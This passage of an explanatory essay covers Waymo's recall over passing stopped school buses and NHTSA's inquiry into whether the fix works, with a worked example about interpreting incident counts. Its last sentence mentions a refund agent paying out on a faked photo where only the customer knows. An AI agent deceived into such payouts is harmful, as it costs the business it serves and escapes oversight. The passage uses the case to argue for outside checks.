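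California's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Installing an update does not prove that a problem has been corrected, as another Waymo recall shows. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and it said the corrected version was fully installed by 17 November 2025. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the installation date.

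The count alone doesn't show that the update made no difference. Suppose there were eight incidents in the two months before the update and 12 in the year after. Most would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen from four to one. More cars on the road or greater public attention would also raise the count. Even so, each later incident shows that the fault had not gone away entirely, and NHTSA is right to ask whether the correction works on the road rather than whether Waymo installed it.

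NHTSA can ask this question because other people usually see when a car passes a stopped school bus. When the refund agent pays out on a faked photo, the only person outside the company who knows is the customer who sent it.
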